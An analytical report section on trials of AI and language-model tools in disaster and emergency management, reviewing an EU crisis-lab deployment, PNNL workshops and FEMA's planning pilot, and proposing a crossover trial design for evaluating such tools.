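A few agencies have tried language models on their own work and published what happened. The most detailed account comes from the European Commission's crisis laboratory, whose analysts monitor disasters and conflicts around the world and draft the Daily Flash, a bulletin for the EU's emergency coordination center. *Artificial Intelligence applied to disasters and crises management* (Galliano, Bitussi and colleagues, 2024) describes how, from January 2023 to July 2024, the laboratory built tools around OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and let its analysts try them.

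Every morning the system posted summaries of the past day's news, translated into English and linked to the originals, in the analysts' Microsoft Teams channels. Analysts could also question a chatbot that answered from the stored articles. The number of sources the analysts covered rose from about six to about eighteen.

GPT-4 had the narrower task of extracting the affected places and losses, such as deaths or people displaced, from a bulletin item an analyst had already written. The analyst checked the result before it went into a database.

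| What the model extracted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Affected places | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The model invented no losses but missed about one in six. A quarter of the places it listed were wrong, and it missed nearly half of those it should have found. Three problems make these scores rough. Galliano and colleagues report 1,599 losses found and 312 missed, a total of 1,911, but say the test set contained 1,361. The answer key was apparently made from the system's own earlier drafts, corrected by analysts, which could inflate the model's scores. But the analysts had often left out places that the text mentioned, so some of the places counted as wrong were right.

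The analysts liked the tools overall, especially the translation, but many still felt at risk of being overwhelmed and wanted a stricter selection of news. Several preferred the Commission's general in-house chatbot to the one built for them. Galliano and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of data behind the general chatbot. An agency considering a specialized product should therefore compare it with a general chatbot as well as with no tool.

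Galliano and colleagues conclude that the tools save a good deal of time, but they chose to rely on users' experience "instead of figures" and give no timings. They also warn that the model's text is convincing even when wrong, and that proofreading all of it would cancel the benefit. The saving therefore depends on how much checking people do. Suppose an item takes 20 minutes to write by hand. If an analyst reads the model's draft in 2 minutes, the tool seems to save 18 minutes. If the analyst also spends 12 minutes comparing the draft with its sources, the tool saves 6.

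The software took a lot of work to maintain. OpenAI's and Microsoft's tools were still previews, and updates broke the laboratory's code several times, so the developers had to rewrite parts of it. The same input could also produce different outputs, which makes errors hard to trace. The laboratory had programmers to deal with these problems, but few counties do.

The extraction tool came closest to routine use. It was added to the form where analysts write the bulletin, and by the end of October 2024 they had used it on 913 items. The task suited a language model because analysts already had the text in front of them and could quickly check each entry.

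### Workshops with imaginary tools

In *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, Betzsold, Otte and colleagues (2025) describe three "exercises" that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) held in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle in the spring of 2025. Emergency managers, firefighters, police and others identified their worst problems in reducing long-term risks, then designed solutions by choosing from cards that described what a technology does, what it looks like and how people control it. Participants did not try out a working tool.

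Participants imagined 13 tools, including one that searches for grants and one that fills in draft alerts from live data. They also discussed what might go wrong. For example, if every county used the same grant finder and got the same results, none would gain an advantage.

The most common reason for rejecting a tool was that staff would not know how to use it. Participants expected people to hesitate over tools they used only in emergencies and wanted the tools to be part of everyday work. They were comfortable with AI working like a capable intern, with a supervisor who gives the instructions and reviews the results.

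The groups disagreed about how tools should deliver information. One in Boulder designed a risk library where users look up what they need, so that notifications would not overwhelm them. One in Seattle wanted a warning system that sends managers suggestions unprompted. Betzsold and colleagues conclude that technologies should generally send information without waiting for a request, but the groups may have differed simply because of their tasks, since people have time to look things up when they plan for floods but little when they warn residents about one.

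The workshops are a useful source of requirements, but they can't show whether any of these tools would work or whether staff would use them.

### FEMA's planning pilot

Local governments write hazard mitigation plans, which set out how they will reduce the damage from future disasters and must meet federal requirements. FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* describes an attempt to help communities write these plans with generative AI. For the pilot, the agency chose Region II, which includes New York and Puerto Rico, and Region VI, which includes Texas and Louisiana, because their communities are varied.

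Drafting emergency plans was a sensible first task for language models because a plan takes months to prepare, and officials read a draft long before anyone's safety depends on it. Success would also be easy to measure, for example by the hours a town spends on its plan, the number of corrections reviewers ask for and the time until approval.

FEMA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), had tested this and two other generative AI pilots by October 2024, according to Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden's AI order* (2024). DHS called all three successful. It said the lesson from FEMA's pilot was that helping users understand AI and getting feedback from communities is "an important first step". FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* reasonably inferred that the project was still in a preliminary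 phase. DHS's announcement gave no figures on whether the plans were better or quicker to write.

In January 2025, DHS (2025) used the pilot as a case study in a playbook for state and local governments. It is unclear whether FEMA continued the pilot after that.

FEMA waived parts of its 2022 planning guide in April 2025, according to *Ready Nation Policy 04.11.25* (2025), a newsletter from NEMA, the association of state emergency management directors. The waiver covered requirements on underserved communities, socially vulnerable populations and climate change, and was to last until FEMA revised the guide. Once the waiver took effect, any drafting tool that still followed the 2022 guide would have asked towns for sections they no longer had to write.

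### Why tools fail

| Cause | Example | Would a more capable model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong task | Copenhagen's alerts mostly concerned cardiac arrests that dispatchers would have recognized anyway | No |
| Stale data | Cal Fire's chatbot gave a containment figure that was six days old | No |
| No owner | Nobody revised the keywords during Dortmund's trial | Partly, since a language model needs no keywords |
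| Lost data source | Monitoring tools ran on Twitter's free data | No |
| Lost connection | Fewer than half of the Sudanese volunteers surveyed had stable enough internet | Only if it runs on a local computer |
| No measure of success | FEMA announced no figures for its planning pilot | No |

A single failure can have several causes. Stale data is often a sign that a tool has no owner, a named person whose job includes keeping it correct. Prototypes are especially prone to this because the researchers who built them move on when the grant ends. A lack of measures hides the other causes. For example, an agency that doesn't count errors won't notice that the data has gone stale.

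The table also helps explain why a much better model can bring an agency little improvement. Better reading reduces false alarms and wrong labels, which matter a great deal in filtering, but it does little about most of the causes in the table. An agency can deal with several of those causes before it chooses a model.

### When a cheap failure is worth it

Defenders of early pilots can argue that this list is unfair because some pilots ought to fail, since it is cheaper to discover a bad idea in two regions than in fifty states. The three DHS pilots were expected to cost a total of about $5 million, according to FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects*.

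The argument holds if the result can change a decision. Let c be the cost of the pilot, L the loss from rolling out a bad tool everywhere, and q the probability that the pilot stops such a rollout. The pilot pays for itself on average if

qL > c.

Suppose FEMA's pilot cost a third of the $5 million, about $1.7 million, and a failed national rollout would waste $20 million. The pilot is then worthwhile if it has more than about an 8.5% chance of preventing that waste, which is a low threshold. But if nobody has decided which result would stop the project, that chance is close to zero, and even a very cheap pilot loses money.

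A failed trial also has to do little harm to everyone it affects and waste little of their time. A clumsy draft of a mitigation plan wastes an official's afternoon, but a wrong prompt on a 911 call can do far more harm to the caller, who never agreed to take part. In a one-person office, a trial that takes two hours a week for six months uses 52 hours that would have gone to other duties, which is more than a full working week. Staff who have wasted that time on one tool will be less willing to try the next.

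Finally, other agencies have to be able to learn from a trial. The Commission's laboratory did well on this because it published the low scores for places, the analysts' preference for another chatbot and the trouble with updates. FEMA's pilot was low-risk, but its lesson about understanding and feedback is of little use to a county in another state.

### A trial that would give evidence

Suppose Millbrook County wants a tool that reads residents' messages and lists the actionable reports, the kind of use that participants in the AIDE workshops rated most valuable. The county should set its criteria for judging the tool before signing a contract, while it can still turn the tool down. The DHS (2025) playbook checklist likewise calls for agencies to settle on their measures and monitor results throughout the pilot.

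The county might plant 60 actionable reports among thousands of messages from a past flood. It could then require that staff using the tool find at least 48 of them, spend no more than half the hours they do now, including time for checking, and never pass an invented detail to a dispatcher. It should also name the tool's owner and ask the company some of the questions Jensen and colleagues suggest, including what happens if the connection drops for ten minutes or a day, what else the county has to buy, and what it will all cost in the first year and after that.

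Next, the county needs to know how well its staff do without the tool. Comparing a team that has the tool with one that doesn't can mislead, because one team may be better anyway. Team A should therefore use the tool in the first simulated flood while team B works as it does now, and the teams should swap for the second.

| | Found with the tool | Found without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
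| Flood 1 | 50 (team A) | 40 (team B) | +10 |
| Flood 2 | 44 (team B) | 46 (team A) | −2 |

The average difference is (10 − 2) / 2 = 4 reports. Each row compares the teams on the same flood, which cancels the flood's difficulty, and averaging the rows cancels the difference in skill. A county that ran only the first flood would have credited the tool with ten extra reports. With the tool, the teams found 47 reports on average, one short of the requirement. Because the county set the requirement in advance, it can't lower it to 47 after seeing the result.

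Two teams are too few to rule out luck, so several counties should run the same trial, and half of them should reverse which team starts with the tool. At least one round should use an ordinary chatbot in place of the specialized product. Sixty planted reports can't prove that a tool is safe, because even if staff using it missed none, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

The county then has to test a surge by replaying the messages at ten times the normal speed. Suppose the tool forwards 30 reports an hour and staff can check 20. After six hours, 60 reports are waiting, and a new one will take three hours to be read. A rescue boat could then arrive too late, even if the tool is as accurate as before. The replay also shows whether the company limits how many requests a customer can send at once.

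For the outage test, someone should disconnect the tool without telling the team. The worst result is that the screen keeps showing the last list as if it were current. The trial should record how long staff take to notice the outage, whether they can still do the job by hand, and whether the tool catches up on missed messages after reconnection. The test is worth repeating after a few months of use, when staff may be out of practice at working without the tool.

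Simulated floods can't test everything, so the counties should keep the tool running during real events and record what it would have recommended and what staff did. Six months after the project team leaves, somebody should count how many people still use the tool.

Millbrook can hardly do all this alone. A state or a professional association could run the trial once for many counties. Jensen and colleagues propose an independent clearinghouse, similar to Consumer Reports, that would evaluate products and write standard buyer's guides. The clearinghouse would help small offices most if it also published failed trials, which vendors have little reason to advertise.
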